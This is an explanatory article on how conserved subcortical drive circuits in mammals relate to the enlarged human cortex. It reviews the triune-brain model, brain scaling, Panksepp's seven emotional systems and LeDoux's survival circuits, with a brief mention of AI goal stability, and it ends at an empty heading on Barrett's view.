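# Shared mammalian drive circuits and the enlarged human cortex

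## The brain regions involved and what it means for motivation to be conserved

Every mammal's brain has a layered outer sheet, the neocortex (hereafter the cortex), and beneath it smaller structures that regulate hunger, thirst, fear, attack, sex, attachment and play. These deep structures look much alike in a rat, a chimpanzee and a person, but humans have far more cortex than chimpanzees, especially in the areas that handle language, planning and other abstract work. Neuroscientists disagree about what this contrast means for motivation. Some hold that all mammals share a set of basic emotions, while others accept that the circuits are shared but doubt that the emotions are. Still others argue that the cortex and the deep structures evolve by different rules. Some people who work on AI safety have also asked whether the pattern offers any guide to what happens to an AI system's goals as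 the system grows.

### The parts and how they connect

The cortex is a sheet a few millimetres thick. Its primary sensory areas receive signals that began in the eyes, ears and skin, and its primary motor area sends commands toward the muscles. Most of the rest is association cortex, which lies mainly in the prefrontal, parietal and temporal regions. Anatomists often arrange the cortex along a line, with the primary areas at one end and the association areas at the other. *Mapping the microstructure of human cerebral cortex in vivo with diffusion MRI* shows that the fine structure of the tissue changes along the same line. *Gradients of connectivity distance in the cerebral cortex of the macaque monkey* indicates that macaque association areas receive input from more widely scattered parts of the cortex than primary areas do, which fits a role in combining information.

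Anatomists call everything beneath the cortex subcortical. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized subcortical region near the base of the brain, consists of many distinct cell groups. It regulates feeding, body temperature, daily rhythms and sexual behaviour, partly through nerves and partly through hormones. In *Integration of cortical inputs in the lateral hypothalamus*, Razenberg, de Greef and colleagues (2026) report about 30 neuron types in its lateral part alone, many of them with a role in feeding.

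The periaqueductal gray, or PAG, is a column of tissue in the midbrain that organises defence, attack, vocal calls and play. The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups in the temporal lobe, links sights, sounds and smells to threat, reward and social responses. The striatum, a larger structure, helps select and learn actions and depends on the chemical messenger dopamine. According to *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022), a burst of dopamine when food intake rises strengthens the link between an animal's situation and the action it took there.

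Signals between the cortex and these structures run both ways. Razenberg and colleagues traced the downward route in mice. They made neurons in chosen cortical areas sensitive to light, cut thin slices of brain, and flashed light on the slices while recording from single cells in the lateral hypothalamus. The medial prefrontal cortex, an association area, was the strongest cortical source of input. Its fibres ended preferentially on hypothalamic cells that send fibres back to it. Below the cortex, Hahn and Swanson (2015), in *Connections of the juxtaventromedial region of the lateral hypothalamic area*, injected tracers into one small zone of the rat hypothalamus and found that it sends fibres to the PAG and receives fibres from the amygdala.

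The human evidence is less direct. Lee, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Architecture of the Human Hypothalamus*, scanned 104 adults at rest and measured how closely activity in the hypothalamus correlated with activity in the cortex. The average correlation was about 0.12 for a network of mainly prefrontal, cingulate and insular areas, and 0.03 for a network of mostly sensory and motor areas. Both figures are low, and a correlation doesn't show which region drives the other. Still, the stronger correlations are with the areas that send fibres to the hypothalamus in rodents.

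### The triune brain, and why anatomists rejected it

The best-known account of how these parts relate is wrong. In the 1960s the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean proposed that the human brain is "triune", three brains in one. The oldest, which he traced to reptiles, consisted of the brainstem and the basal ganglia (the striatum and its neighbours) and controlled movement and basic bodily functions. In his account, early mammals added the limbic system, which includes the amygdala and produces emotion, and later mammals added the cortex, which reasons. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) quotes his suggestion to picture them as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

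Steffen and colleagues dispute the claim that MacLean's three brains are independent. An emotional response comes with activity in the cortex and brainstem as well as the amygdala, and the hippocampus, which MacLean's scheme treats as emotional, mainly serves memory. The cortex and hypothalamus are also connected in both directions, which is further evidence against independence. Steffen and colleagues also reject the order in which the three brains supposedly evolved, as do Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. Cesario and colleagues report that neurobiologists long ago abandoned the idea that new structures were added on top of old ones, although introductory psychology textbooks still teach it.

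The case against MacLean's order rests on homology. Structures in two species are homologous if the species inherited them from the same structure in a common ancestor. A bat's wing is homologous to a human arm but not to a fly's wing. Appearance and position can mislead, so anatomists now also compare which genes are active in the cells.

*A lamprey neural cell type atlas* (Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues, 2023) compares the brain of the mouse with that of the sea lamprey, a jawless fish whose line split from that of the jawed vertebrates some 515 to 645 million years ago. The researchers measured gene activity in 159,381 cells from adult and larval lamprey brains, sorted the adult cells into 151 types, and compared these with a mouse atlas. The lamprey has a pallium, the sheet that gives rise to the cortex in mammals, and its excitatory neurons resemble those of mouse cortex. It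 also has a hypothalamus, an amygdala and a striatum. The region earlier anatomists called the striatum has the gene activity of an amygdala, and the cells that match a mammal's striatum sit just below it. Since lampreys and mice both have these parts, their common ancestor very probably had them too, long before there were reptiles or mammals.

Hagfish, the other surviving jawless vertebrates, also have a pallium, hypothalamus and midbrain. Harada, Tamura and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions in *Three-dimensional and molecular brain atlas of the hagfish*, though reviewers rated the study incomplete. Whether the first vertebrates had a cerebellum is disputed, but MacLean's three layers do not depend on the answer. *Five Breakthroughs*, a review of brain evolution, counts the cerebellum among the structures that arose with the first vertebrates, whereas Lamanna and colleagues found no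 proper cerebellum in the lamprey.

There is some truth in the idea of an older and a newer brain. Cisek argues that the ancestors of vertebrates already had something like a hypothalamus, and that the forerunners of the cortex and striatum grew out of part of that region in early vertebrates. But this happened more than 500 million years ago, and every part has kept evolving since. The pallium gave rise to both the cortex and parts of the amygdala, so MacLean's emotional and reasoning layers partly share an origin. Mammals later enlarged and subdivided a sheet that fish already had.

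### Four things "conserved" can mean

If even a lamprey has a hypothalamus, the statement that human motivation is conserved may amount to very little or to a great deal. It can stand for any of four claims:

- Same parts: the two species have homologous structures, cell groups and connections.
- Same settings: those parts respond to the same things, and equally strongly.
- Same feelings: the activity of those parts feels the same to both animals.
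- Same pursuits: both animals end up seeking the same things.

Cisek describes hunger as a feedback loop. When an animal's nutrients run low and food is present, it eats, which restores the nutrients and uses up the food. If there is no food, it looks elsewhere. Every mammal has some version of this loop.

Two animals can share the same brain components but use them differently. Lamanna and colleagues found that the lamprey hypothalamus already makes neuropeptide Y and pro-opiomelanocortin, which in mammals mark neurons that promote and curb eating, respectively. The adults whose cells they sequenced had fed on the blood of other fish earlier in life, but were now migrating upstream to spawn, a journey during which sea lampreys do not eat. They still made both molecules even though they no longer responded to an empty gut by eating. Over longer periods, a component's function can also change.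 *Wolf–Dog–Human*, a review of the social traits the three species share, describes how the oxytocin and vasopressin system first regulated the body's internal balance and later took on roles in reproduction and social behaviour, after a few changes to the hormones themselves.

The most disputed inference in this field is from shared circuits to shared feelings. Two animals with the same settings would start eating at the same level of depletion and stop at the same point, but they might not feel the same thing, and one or both might feel nothing. Cisek's loop would run the same whether or not hunger felt like something, and the human hypothalamus adjusts hormones and body temperature all day without the person noticing.

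The same feelings can lead to different pursuits. Two people may have identical hunger pangs, yet one cooks a meal while the other keeps a religious fast. A hungry mouse searches for seeds, and a hungry person may look for a job. What an animal does about hunger depends on what it has learned about the world, and most of that learning takes place in the cortex and striatum. A larger cortex could therefore change human pursuits enormously even if the feelings, and the parts and settings of the drive circuits, had stayed the same.

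The reverse inference is no safer. Bees and hummingbirds both pursue nectar, with brains that evolved separately for over 500 million years.

Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Tracers and gene atlases can show that two species have the same parts. To compare settings, researchers must vary the stimulus in both species and measure the response. They can see what animals pursue by observing their behaviour. They can only infer what other animals feel, because only humans can report their feelings.

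### How the size of a part changes with the size of the brain

Much of the evidence about human brains concerns size, and here too a single word can hide several claims. As brains get bigger from one species to the next, their parts do not all grow in step. Biologists call the regularity allometric scaling and write it as

Y = aX^b

where X is the size of the whole brain, Y is the size of the part, a is a constant and b is the exponent. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log a + b log X, a straight line with slope b, so researchers can estimate b by plotting many species on logarithmic axes. With an exponent of exactly 1, the part keeps the same share of the brain at every size. Above 1 its share rises as brains grow, and below 1 its share falls.

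If the brain triples in size, the part grows by a factor of 3^b, because the constant a cancels. That factor is about 3.3 for an exponent of 1.1 and about 2.2 for an exponent of 0.7. The table applies these factors to two invented parts, one large like the cortex and one small like a deep structure.

| | Large part, exponent 1.1 | Small part, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Size in a brain of 400 cm³ | 200 cm³ | 4 cm³ |
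| Expected size in a brain of 1,200 cm³ | 670 cm³ | 8.6 cm³ |
| Share of the smaller brain | 50% | 1% |
| Share of the larger brain | 56% | 0.7% |

The small part has more than doubled in size while its share has fallen by more than a quarter, so it has shrunk only in relative terms.

A third measure is size relative to expectation. Suppose the small part measures 10 cm³ in the larger brain instead of the expected 8.6. It is two and a half times as large as in the smaller brain, but its share has fallen from 1% to 0.8%. It is also 16% larger than the scaling rule predicts, which might be a sign that natural selection favoured that part in particular. If the large part measures exactly 670 cm³, it has more than tripled and gained share, but it is only as large as the scaling rule predicts.

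DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, explain why researchers looking for special human adaptations look for brain parts that depart from the size predicted by scaling across species. If a part's share of the brain changes only as the scaling rule predicts, its function may be unchanged. The prediction depends on which species are included and which measure the part is compared with. Human prefrontal cortex looks large relative to the primary visual cortex, which is itself small for a brain of human size, but unremarkable relative to some other regions. The method also tends to make any part that takes up much of the brain look proportional, because it compares that part largely with itself.

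None of the three measures directly indicates how much a part of the brain influences behaviour. The neurons that supply the striatum with dopamine make up a tiny share of the human brain, but the striatum cannot work normally without them.

### Comparing like with like

To test whether the cortex changed while the drive circuits stayed the same, researchers have to compare both across the same pair of species, using the same kind of measurement. The evidence usually cited for the two parts comes from different species and different kinds of measurement. Figures for cortical growth mostly come from comparisons with chimpanzees. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks*, for example, compared scans of 30 humans and 29 chimpanzees and found some association areas up to four times larger in humans. Evidence for conserved drive circuits mostly comes from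 mice and rats.

Mouse studies mostly establish that a cell group or connection exists in both mice and humans, whereas chimpanzee studies measure how much larger a part has become in humans. Together they don't show that the drive circuits have changed less than the cortex. Mice also have a cortex, including a prefrontal area wired to the hypothalamus, and the hypothalamus differs greatly in size between mice and humans. The human line split from the mouse line roughly 90 million years ago and from the chimpanzee line only six or seven million years ago, so a circuit common to mice and humans has lasted much longer than the human and chimpanzee lines have been separate. But even a circuit present in all three species could have changed in how it works during the last few million years, and comparisons with mice alone could not date such a change.

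The mismatch has a practical cause. Lee and colleagues point out that little work exists on the hypothalamus of any primate, and that much of the accepted view of the human one is extended from findings in other vertebrates. They also list reasons to be cautious about doing this. The cell groups of the human hypothalamus have less distinct boundaries than those of other mammals, and some cell populations differ in position and in where their fibres run. It is also oriented differently, so the angle at which anatomists slice it can differ by up to 45 degrees between species.

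If humans and chimpanzees differ, even a well-matched comparison of the two can't show which lineage changed. Only a more distant relative, such as a macaque, can help decide. Harada and colleagues give a much older example. Jawed vertebrates and hagfish share a pattern of gene activity in the embryonic forebrain that lampreys lack, so lampreys probably lost it. Without the hagfish, the pattern might seem to have originated in jawed vertebrates. DeCasien and colleagues describe several cases in which conclusions about brain evolution changed once researchers added more species or more individuals.

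## The view that all mammals share seven emotional systems

Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017), an Estonian-born American neuroscientist, held that mammals inherit the same emotional circuits deep in the brain, and that activity in those circuits feels much the same to a rat as to a person. He named the field affective neuroscience, from "affect", the psychologist's word for the felt side of an emotion.

Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, argues for seven primary emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. Each is an inborn subcortical circuit that produces both an instinctive pattern of action and a feeling. He capitalizes the names to show that RAGE, for example, means a particular circuit and not everything an English speaker means by rage. He did not think that the feelings are identical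 in every species. A rat's FEAR and a person's would both be unpleasant and drive escape, but they could differ in strength, duration and detail. The scheme remains in use, and *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) applies it to psychiatry.

### From four systems to seven

Panksepp came to the subject while working in a mental hospital as a clinical psychology student. According to Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, he decided that better treatments would require understanding emotion and that nobody could do the necessary brain research on people, so he moved to animal experiments.

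The main method was already several decades old. A researcher lowers a thin wire into a chosen spot in an animal's brain, passes a weak current through the tip and watches what the animal does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Swiss physiologist Walter Hess had used it to produce rage or fear in cats by stimulating the hypothalamus. Hess called the attacks "sham rage". Panksepp reports that Hess privately believed the cats were angry, but chose the term so that behaviourist colleagues would not dismiss the work.

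For his dissertation, Panksepp evoked two kinds of attack in rats by electrically stimulating their brains. At some sites the current made a rat lunge at another rat in what looked like anger. At others it made the rat quietly bite a mouse, as a predator would. When he gave the rats control of the current, they worked to turn off the stimulation that caused the lunging and to turn on the stimulation that caused the biting. Two behaviors that an observer might classify as aggression therefore had opposite values for the rat. In much of his later work, he likewise evoked an action and then tested whether the animal sought or avoided the current that evoked it.

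*Toward a general psychobiological theory of emotions* (1982) proposes "at least four" command circuits running through the hypothalamus, for expectancy, rage, fear and panic. Each command circuit sets off a group of movements and bodily changes together. *Emotion*, a summary by UC San Diego, lists separate higher brain regions for each circuit. Rage and fear, for example, involve different parts of the amygdala, while separation distress involves the cingulate cortex and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure closely tied to the amygdala.

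Jaak Panksepp expanded his list of emotional systems from four to seven in his 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience*. He renamed expectancy SEEKING and added LUST, CARE and PLAY. He later changed the name of PANIC, which stood for the distress of a young animal separated from its mother, to GRIEF because few readers had understood the original name.

The table combines the descriptions given by Panksepp, in *Affective neuroscience of the emotional BrainMind* (2010), with the anatomy in the 1998 book.

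| System | What the animal does | Core structures | Main chemical signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Explores, forages and approaches eagerly | Ventral tegmental area, lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens | Dopamine |
| RAGE | Attacks when restrained or thwarted | Medial amygdala, hypothalamus, dorsal PAG | Substance P and glutamate arouse it; opioids and GABA calm it |
| FEAR | Freezes under weak stimulation, flees under strong | Central and basolateral amygdala, hypothalamus, PAG | CRF and neuropeptide Y regulate it; drugs that boost GABA calm it |
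| LUST | Courts and mates | Amygdala, preoptic and ventromedial hypothalamus, PAG | Sex hormones; oxytocin, especially in females; vasopressin, especially in males |
| CARE | Nurses and protects the young | Preoptic hypothalamus, bed nucleus, ventral tegmental area | Oxytocin, prolactin, oestrogen |
| PANIC/GRIEF | Cries when separated | Dorsal PAG, dorsomedial thalamus, bed nucleus, anterior cingulate cortex | Glutamate and CRF arouse it; opioids, oxytocin and prolactin calm it |
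| PLAY | Chases, pounces and wrestles | Parafascicular thalamus, PAG | Opioids, glutamate, acetylcholine |

The ventral tegmental area is a cluster of midbrain cells, many of which make dopamine. The nucleus accumbens is the lower front part of the striatum. Glutamate and GABA are the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, and corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF) is a stress signal.

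No single structure or chemical distinguishes one system from the others. The PAG and hypothalamus appear repeatedly in the table, as do opioids and glutamate. RAGE and FEAR differ in their routes through these regions and in the behaviour that follows when an electrical current excites each route. The two routes run close together, which is how Panksepp explains the phrase "fight or flight".

Experiments on cats show how such a route works. Davis and Montag describe how Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger triggered attacks by stimulating the amygdala, the hypothalamus or the PAG, and then destroyed one region at a time. Attacks triggered from the amygdala disappeared if either the hypothalamus or the PAG was damaged. Attacks triggered from the hypothalamus needed the PAG but not the amygdala, and those triggered from the PAG needed neither of the other regions. Cats with small lesions in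 one part of the PAG no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it. So the PAG is the last of the three regions in the route, and the other two act through it.

### What makes a system primary

Panksepp gives six criteria for a primary emotional system:

- Before any learning, a small set of stimuli can set it off.
- It produces a characteristic instinctive action.
- Its arousal outlasts the event that caused it.
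- It changes how the brain handles incoming sensations.
- It controls learning and helps shape higher thought.
- As the animal matures, higher brain regions come to regulate it.

A laboratory rat that has never met a cat will freeze at the smell of one and stay wary after the smell has gone, which satisfies the first three criteria. A knee-jerk reflex does not qualify, because it ends almost as soon as it begins. A circuit could meet all six criteria without the animal feeling anything, so Panksepp needed a separate argument for his view that animals have feelings.

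He also divided emotional life into three levels. The primary level holds the inborn systems. The secondary level is simple learning, which he believed was mostly unconscious and located largely in the basal ganglia. The tertiary level is thought, such as planning, brooding and deliberate self-control, which depends on the cortex. In Davis and Montag's example, someone disturbs a hornets' nest, gets stung and runs, which takes no learning. Afterwards the place may be frightening because the person has learned to connect it with the stings. Thinking about the stings that evening and planning another route belong to the tertiary level.

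Envy, shame and jealousy are tertiary in this scheme. Panksepp suggested that they may be mixtures of the primary feelings with personal thoughts, and accepted that we can learn little about them from animal experiments. He expected species to be most alike at the primary level and least alike at the tertiary level. He also thought that the two sides of an old dispute in psychology were studying different levels, and that distinguishing the levels could settle it. One side believes in a fixed set of basic emotions, while the other believes that there are only degrees of pleasantness and arousal, which people divide into categories using words.

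Early in an animal's life the primary systems train the cortex, and later the cortex restrains or prolongs their activity. Panksepp's *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications* describes the newborn cortex as close to a blank slate. Davis and Montag support this with studies of people blind from an early age, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read braille, and of ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process vision after surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes. These cases show that a cortical area can take on work from another sense, but not that the cortex starts out blank. Visual cortex sits in the same place in nearly everyone, which suggests that a good deal of the layout is inborn.

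If Panksepp was right, the enlargement of the human cortex gave people new blends of feeling but no new primary emotion.

### SEEKING, and the difference between wanting and liking

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into rats' brains and found that some rats kept returning to the place where they had received electrical stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the septal area pressed a lever hundreds of times an hour to receive it. Researchers later found that many of the sites where stimulation worked best lay along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that connects the midbrain with the hypothalamus and the front of the brain. Dopamine neurons send fibres along the same path to the nucleus accumbens and frontal cortex. Many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centre and that dopamine was its chemical.

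Rats stimulated along this tract sniff, search and move forward as though something good were about to happen, whereas an animal that has just had something pleasant might be expected to settle down. Panksepp therefore rejected the idea of a "pleasure or reinforcement system" and described a general system for pursuing whatever the animal needs, such as food or a mate. Damage to the tract on both sides of the brain leaves animals with little motivation to pursue anything. Panksepp thought that the same system sustains curiosity in people, and that it is underactive in depression and overactive in mania.

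Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, provided the clearest evidence against the view that dopamine produces pleasure. He measured pleasure by facial reactions, which don't depend on how hard an animal works. Rats lick their lips rhythmically when they taste sugar water and gape at a bitter taste, and human babies react in similar ways. Berridge and his colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in rats' striatum. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as before when researchers put sugar in their mouths. In a later experiment, mutant mice with too much dopamine ran faster toward a sweet reward than normal mice but showed no more enjoyment when they tasted it. Opioid drugs injected into small spots in the nucleus accumbens did increase the licking.

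Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting" much more than "liking". He uses quotation marks because "wanting" here means a pull toward a reward and the cues that predict it, and this pull can operate without conscious desire.

This supports Panksepp's description of what the dopamine system does, but fits less well with his account of how it feels. He held that SEEKING has a pleasant feeling of its own, an eager excitement that differs from the pleasure of eating, and lip-licking can't test for that feeling. Panksepp also moved Berridge's "wanting" up to the secondary level and placed the "reward prediction error" that Wolfram Schultz found at the tertiary level. This signal shows how far a reward exceeds or falls short of what the animal expected. Schultz recorded it from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, well within the SEEKING system, so placing it at the tertiary level is odd.

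Judith Toronchuk and George Ellis, who work within Panksepp's framework, split SEEKING into two components in a table in *Affective Neuronal Selection*. The "liking" component relies mainly on the brain's own opioids and related substances, and the "wanting" component relies on dopamine and glutamate, though the two overlap in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring ventral pallidum. SEEKING, the best studied of the seven systems, may therefore be two processes that usually run together.

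### Separation distress and the opioid hypothesis

Young mammals that depend on their mothers cry when they are left alone, and the cries bring the mother back. In the early 1970s, soon after researchers discovered that the brain has its own opioids, Panksepp noticed that this distress resembled drug withdrawal. Davis and Montag add that he had noticed how often opioid addicts came from socially marginal families. He wondered whether companionship and opioids might comfort an animal through the same chemistry.

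His group at Bowling Green State University first tested this on puppies and found that isolated puppies cried less when given low doses of morphine. The low dose is important because a large one would sedate a puppy regardless of how it felt about being alone.

The group then looked for the circuit in guinea pigs, whose young call loudly when separated. They moved an electrode from site to site and noted where the current produced the calls. These sites formed a path from the PAG up through the dorsomedial thalamus to the preoptic area and the bed nucleus, ending in the anterior cingulate cortex. Panksepp compares this map with brain scans of people recalling sad events and finds the regions similar. The scans can't show that the same cells are active, or that the activity causes the sadness.

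In 1980 Panksepp published the opioid hypothesis of social attachment. According to the hypothesis, contact with a familiar companion releases opioids in a young animal's brain, which feels comforting. Separation lowers opioid activity, and the animal becomes distressed, much as an addict does without the drug. Reunion restores opioid activity and ends the distress. After enough repetitions, the animal becomes attached to that companion.

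If attachment depends on the brain's own opioids, an animal that can't respond to them normally should form a weaker attachment. In 2004 Anna Moles, Brigitte Kieffer and Francesca D'Amato reported such a result in mice lacking the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, morphine's main target. The pups called less when the researchers took them from their mothers, and they showed no preference for their own mother's smell. They still called normally when they were cold or smelled a strange male, so they had not lost the ability to call. The result makes better sense if the pups had never formed the bond and so were less distressed by separation. If they had formed it and were only deprived of opioid comfort, as in withdrawal, they might have cried more.

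Oxytocin and prolactin, like opioids, calm separation distress, and Panksepp called all three the major bonding chemistries of the mammalian brain. He thought the system behind separation distress had evolved from older circuits for physical pain well over a hundred million years ago, and pointed to a homologous system in birds.

### From action to feeling

Most neuroscientists would accept much of this without agreeing that a rat feels grief or rage. Panksepp thought the same experiments also established that animals have these feelings, and he explained his reasoning in his 2011 paper.

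Animals will press a lever to start electrical brain stimulation that produces SEEKING or play calls, and they learn to escape stimulation that produces RAGE or FEAR. They return to places where they received the rewarding kind and avoid places where they received the punishing kind. The experiments involve no food or injury, so the reward or punishment must come from activity inside the brain. In people, rewards and punishments ordinarily come with feelings, and patients report strong emotions when doctors stimulate comparable sites. Since the circuits are homologous, Panksepp concludes from this evidence that other mammals also feel something when these circuits are active.

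Rats make long calls at about 22 kilohertz in unpleasant situations and short chirps at about 50 kilohertz when they play or when a person tickles them. Both are too high for people to hear. Panksepp reports that rats would work to receive an electric current at any brain site where it produced the chirps. He treated the chirps as the nearest thing to a rat's own report of its mood.

Panksepp also located the feelings in the subcortical circuits themselves. Electrical stimulation can reward or punish an animal at the lowest currents in old regions such as the periaqueductal gray (PAG), while higher regions need larger currents. Stimulating the cortex rarely has a strong effect of either kind, and rats still play after surgeons have removed it. He took the instinctive action and the raw feeling to be two aspects of one process in the same cells, a position that *Affective consciousness* (2005)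 calls dual-aspect monism. He thought it less likely that the feeling arises only when a higher region registers what the lower circuit is doing, because that adds a step he considered unnecessary.

Panksepp argued from the weight of evidence and did not claim to have proved his view. He granted that an animal's choices reveal whether a state is good or bad for it, but not exactly what the state is like. He put the burden of proof on those who say that rewards and punishments guide rats without any feeling, and thought they should show that this routinely happens in people. Critics such as Joseph LeDoux and Lisa Feldman Barrett reject the inference from circuits to emotions altogether.

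One weakness in the argument involves what Berridge calls "wanting". If the brain can make an animal pursue something without liking it, and perhaps without consciously desiring it, then lever-pressing shows that the current attracts the rat, but not that the rat enjoys it. Panksepp could answer that the rat feels eagerness, but it would press the lever in the same way if it felt nothing. Avoiding a current likewise doesn't show that the rat feels anything.

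The argument from small currents is also weaker than it looks. A weak current applied to the optic nerve can make a person see flashes of light because the fibres are packed closely together, but this is not evidence that seeing takes place in the nerve. Low thresholds in the PAG show that stimulating it is an effective way to drive emotional behaviour, but they do not establish where any feeling arises.

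The results of the stimulation experiments were less consistent than summaries suggest. *Jaak Panksepp*, a page of notes on the website How Emotions Are Made, quotes a researcher who says that in many cases stimulated animals show no specific behaviour at all, despite careful placement of the electrodes, and that results vary a great deal even in rats. Stimulation does work reliably at some sites, but the map of seven distinct systems seems partly to be a selection of the clearest cases.

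Panksepp wanted his theory judged by its predictions, and he hoped that some would lead to new psychiatric drugs. One candidate antidepressant, GLYX-13, came partly from research on playing and chirping rats, and Panksepp reported promising early trials in people. In 2019 its owner, Allergan, announced that the drug had done no better than placebo in three late-stage trials. This doesn't show that rats feel no joy, since a drug can fail for many reasons, but it removed one of the practical successes Panksepp had hoped to cite.

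### Why seven

Panksepp arrived at seven by counting the emotional actions that he thought electrodes, drugs and lesions had shown to be distinct. The theory doesn't require that number, and he usually wrote "at least seven". In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* he suggested that there may be as many subcortical feeling systems as natural emotional action systems.

There is less evidence that the feelings are separate than that the actions are. Rats can learn to tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septal area, and animals can tell morphine from cocaine, though both are rewarding. So there is probably more than one kind of good feeling, if these are feelings at all. Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to the theory, say that much more research is needed before anyone can be sure how many there are.

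The seven systems do not cover every motivation that mammals inherit. They exclude hunger, perhaps the most obvious shared drive, and thirst. Panksepp regarded both as primary too, but classed them separately as homeostatic affects, which track the state of the body. He classed pain and bad tastes as sensory affects, which are tied closely to a particular stimulus. He left out social dominance because he thought that animals acquire it through experience.

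The longest argument has been over whether disgust is an eighth system. Toronchuk and Ellis proposed in 2007 that it is, and that it protects the body from infection as FEAR protects it from predators. Panksepp replied that disgust is closer to a sensory reflex, and that counting it would mean counting hunger, thirst and fatigue too. Tolchinsky, Ellis and colleagues revived the proposal in *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance* (2024) by distinguishing disgust from distaste. Distaste, such as a rat's rejection of bitter quinine, takes only a simple reflex and occurs even without a cortex. Disgust can begin with a sight, a smell or a slimy texture, it can outlast its cause, and it makes an animal avoid contamination before touching anything. If this distinction holds, disgust meets most of Panksepp's own criteria for an emotional system.

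Tolchinsky and colleagues also suggest why Panksepp might have missed disgust. He did much of his stimulation work in rats, which can't vomit, so an electrode could have activated a disgust circuit without producing anything an observer would recognise. Xie and colleagues described a retching-like movement in mice only in 2022, when they also labelled the neurons involved and switched them off. The limits of electrical stimulation seem a fair criticism of the whole list, since it can reveal only systems that produce visible actions in the species studied. The case for disgust is also difficult because Toronchuk and Ellis give a major role to the insula, a region of cortex, while Panksepp's systems are supposed to work without a cortex.

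The two sides also disagree about the criteria for an emotional system. In his 2007 reply, Panksepp listed seven, the last being that the system must generate feelings relevant to psychiatry. Tolchinsky and colleagues object that this can't be checked independently, because the causes of most psychiatric conditions are in dispute.

Newer methods raise the harder question of whether each emotion has one circuit. An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, along with fibres passing through. Researchers can now use light or a drug to turn on or off only one genetically defined type of neuron.

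Some of the results support Panksepp. Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus do set off whole instinctive behaviours, in regions he had identified. But the divisions between systems do not always match his. In 2014 David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology used light to activate one type of neuron in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Weak light made the mice mount, and stronger light made them attack. In Panksepp's terms, the same group of cells served both LUST and RAGE, depending on how active it was.

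FEAR, however, seems to be more than one system. Bianca Silva, Cornelius Gross and colleagues found in 2013 that mice need one population of hypothalamic neurons to defend themselves against a predator and another against an aggressive mouse. An electric current that reached both populations would have seemed to activate a single fear system.

CARE divides in another way, by where its neurons send their fibres. In 2018 Johannes Kohl, Catherine Dulac and colleagues studied neurons in the preoptic hypothalamus that are active whenever a mouse looks after pups. The neurons share a genetic marker, but one group projects to the PAG and promotes grooming of the pups. Another projects to the ventral tegmental area and makes the mouse work harder to reach them, and a third projects to the amygdala and reduces its interest in other adults. These groups could be counted as one system with several outputs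 or as several systems that usually act together. The choice is partly a matter of definition, and the number seven depends on it.

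## The view that mammals share survival circuits but not emotions

Joseph LeDoux and Lisa Feldman Barrett both reject Panksepp's inference from shared circuits to shared emotions, but for different reasons. LeDoux, a neuroscientist at New York University known for studying how rats learn about threats, accepts that mammals inherit survival circuits but thinks that the feeling of fear also depends on the cortex. Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, thinks that "fear" and "anger" are categories people learn, and that neither has its own circuit.

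### LeDoux's survival circuits

LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, proposed the term "survival circuit" so that researchers could compare species without first deciding what an emotion is. A survival circuit detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and organises the response. His minimum list covers defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction. He thinks there is strong evidence that mammals share these mechanisms. When a rodent smells a predator, for example, signals pass from the nose to the medial amygdala, then through two cell groups in the hypothalamus to the dorsal PAG.

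This list divides behaviour differently from Panksepp's. It includes hunger and thirst, which Panksepp kept separate from the emotions, but no circuit for anger. LeDoux assigned attacks to the defence, reproduction or feeding circuit, depending on whether the animal is protecting itself, fighting a rival for a mate or catching prey. He expected that researchers would have to divide his categories further, and doubted that there is only one circuit for defence.

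When a threat activates a defence circuit, the animal freezes or flees, and stress hormones enter its blood. The amygdala also causes other cell groups to release noradrenaline, dopamine and similar chemicals across the brain, which sharpens attention and helps the animal form and retrieve memories. LeDoux calls this whole condition a global organismic state and thinks it can exist without anything a person would call a feeling.

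In LeDoux's account, a feeling begins when a network that includes prefrontal and parietal cortex represents this state and the brain matches it with memories of similar ones. Language then lets people make finer distinctions within the experience, and English has more than 30 words for shades of fear. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an important part of the network, is absent in most other mammals and less developed in other primates than in humans, and no other animal has language. LeDoux therefore thinks it a mistake to assume that a freezing rat feels what a frightened person feels, though he leaves open that it may feel something, perhaps a crude sense of good or bad.

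In 2017 LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown added that an emotion requires a representation of oneself. On this view, being afraid means being aware that one is in danger. *The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary from Panksepp's side, objects that an animal could have a simpler, implicit sense of self and, with it, a simpler emotion.

Part of this argument depends on how fear is defined. If only a creature with an abstract idea of itself can be afraid, then most animals are never afraid, whatever they go through when they meet a predator. It is a factual question whether feelings depend on the brain areas LeDoux names, but he grants that researchers still understand little about how the human brain produces feelings. His case for those areas relies mainly on general theories of consciousness. The absence of a prefrontal area in rats is evidence against their feeling fear only if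 humans need that area to feel afraid.

### Barrett's constructed emotions

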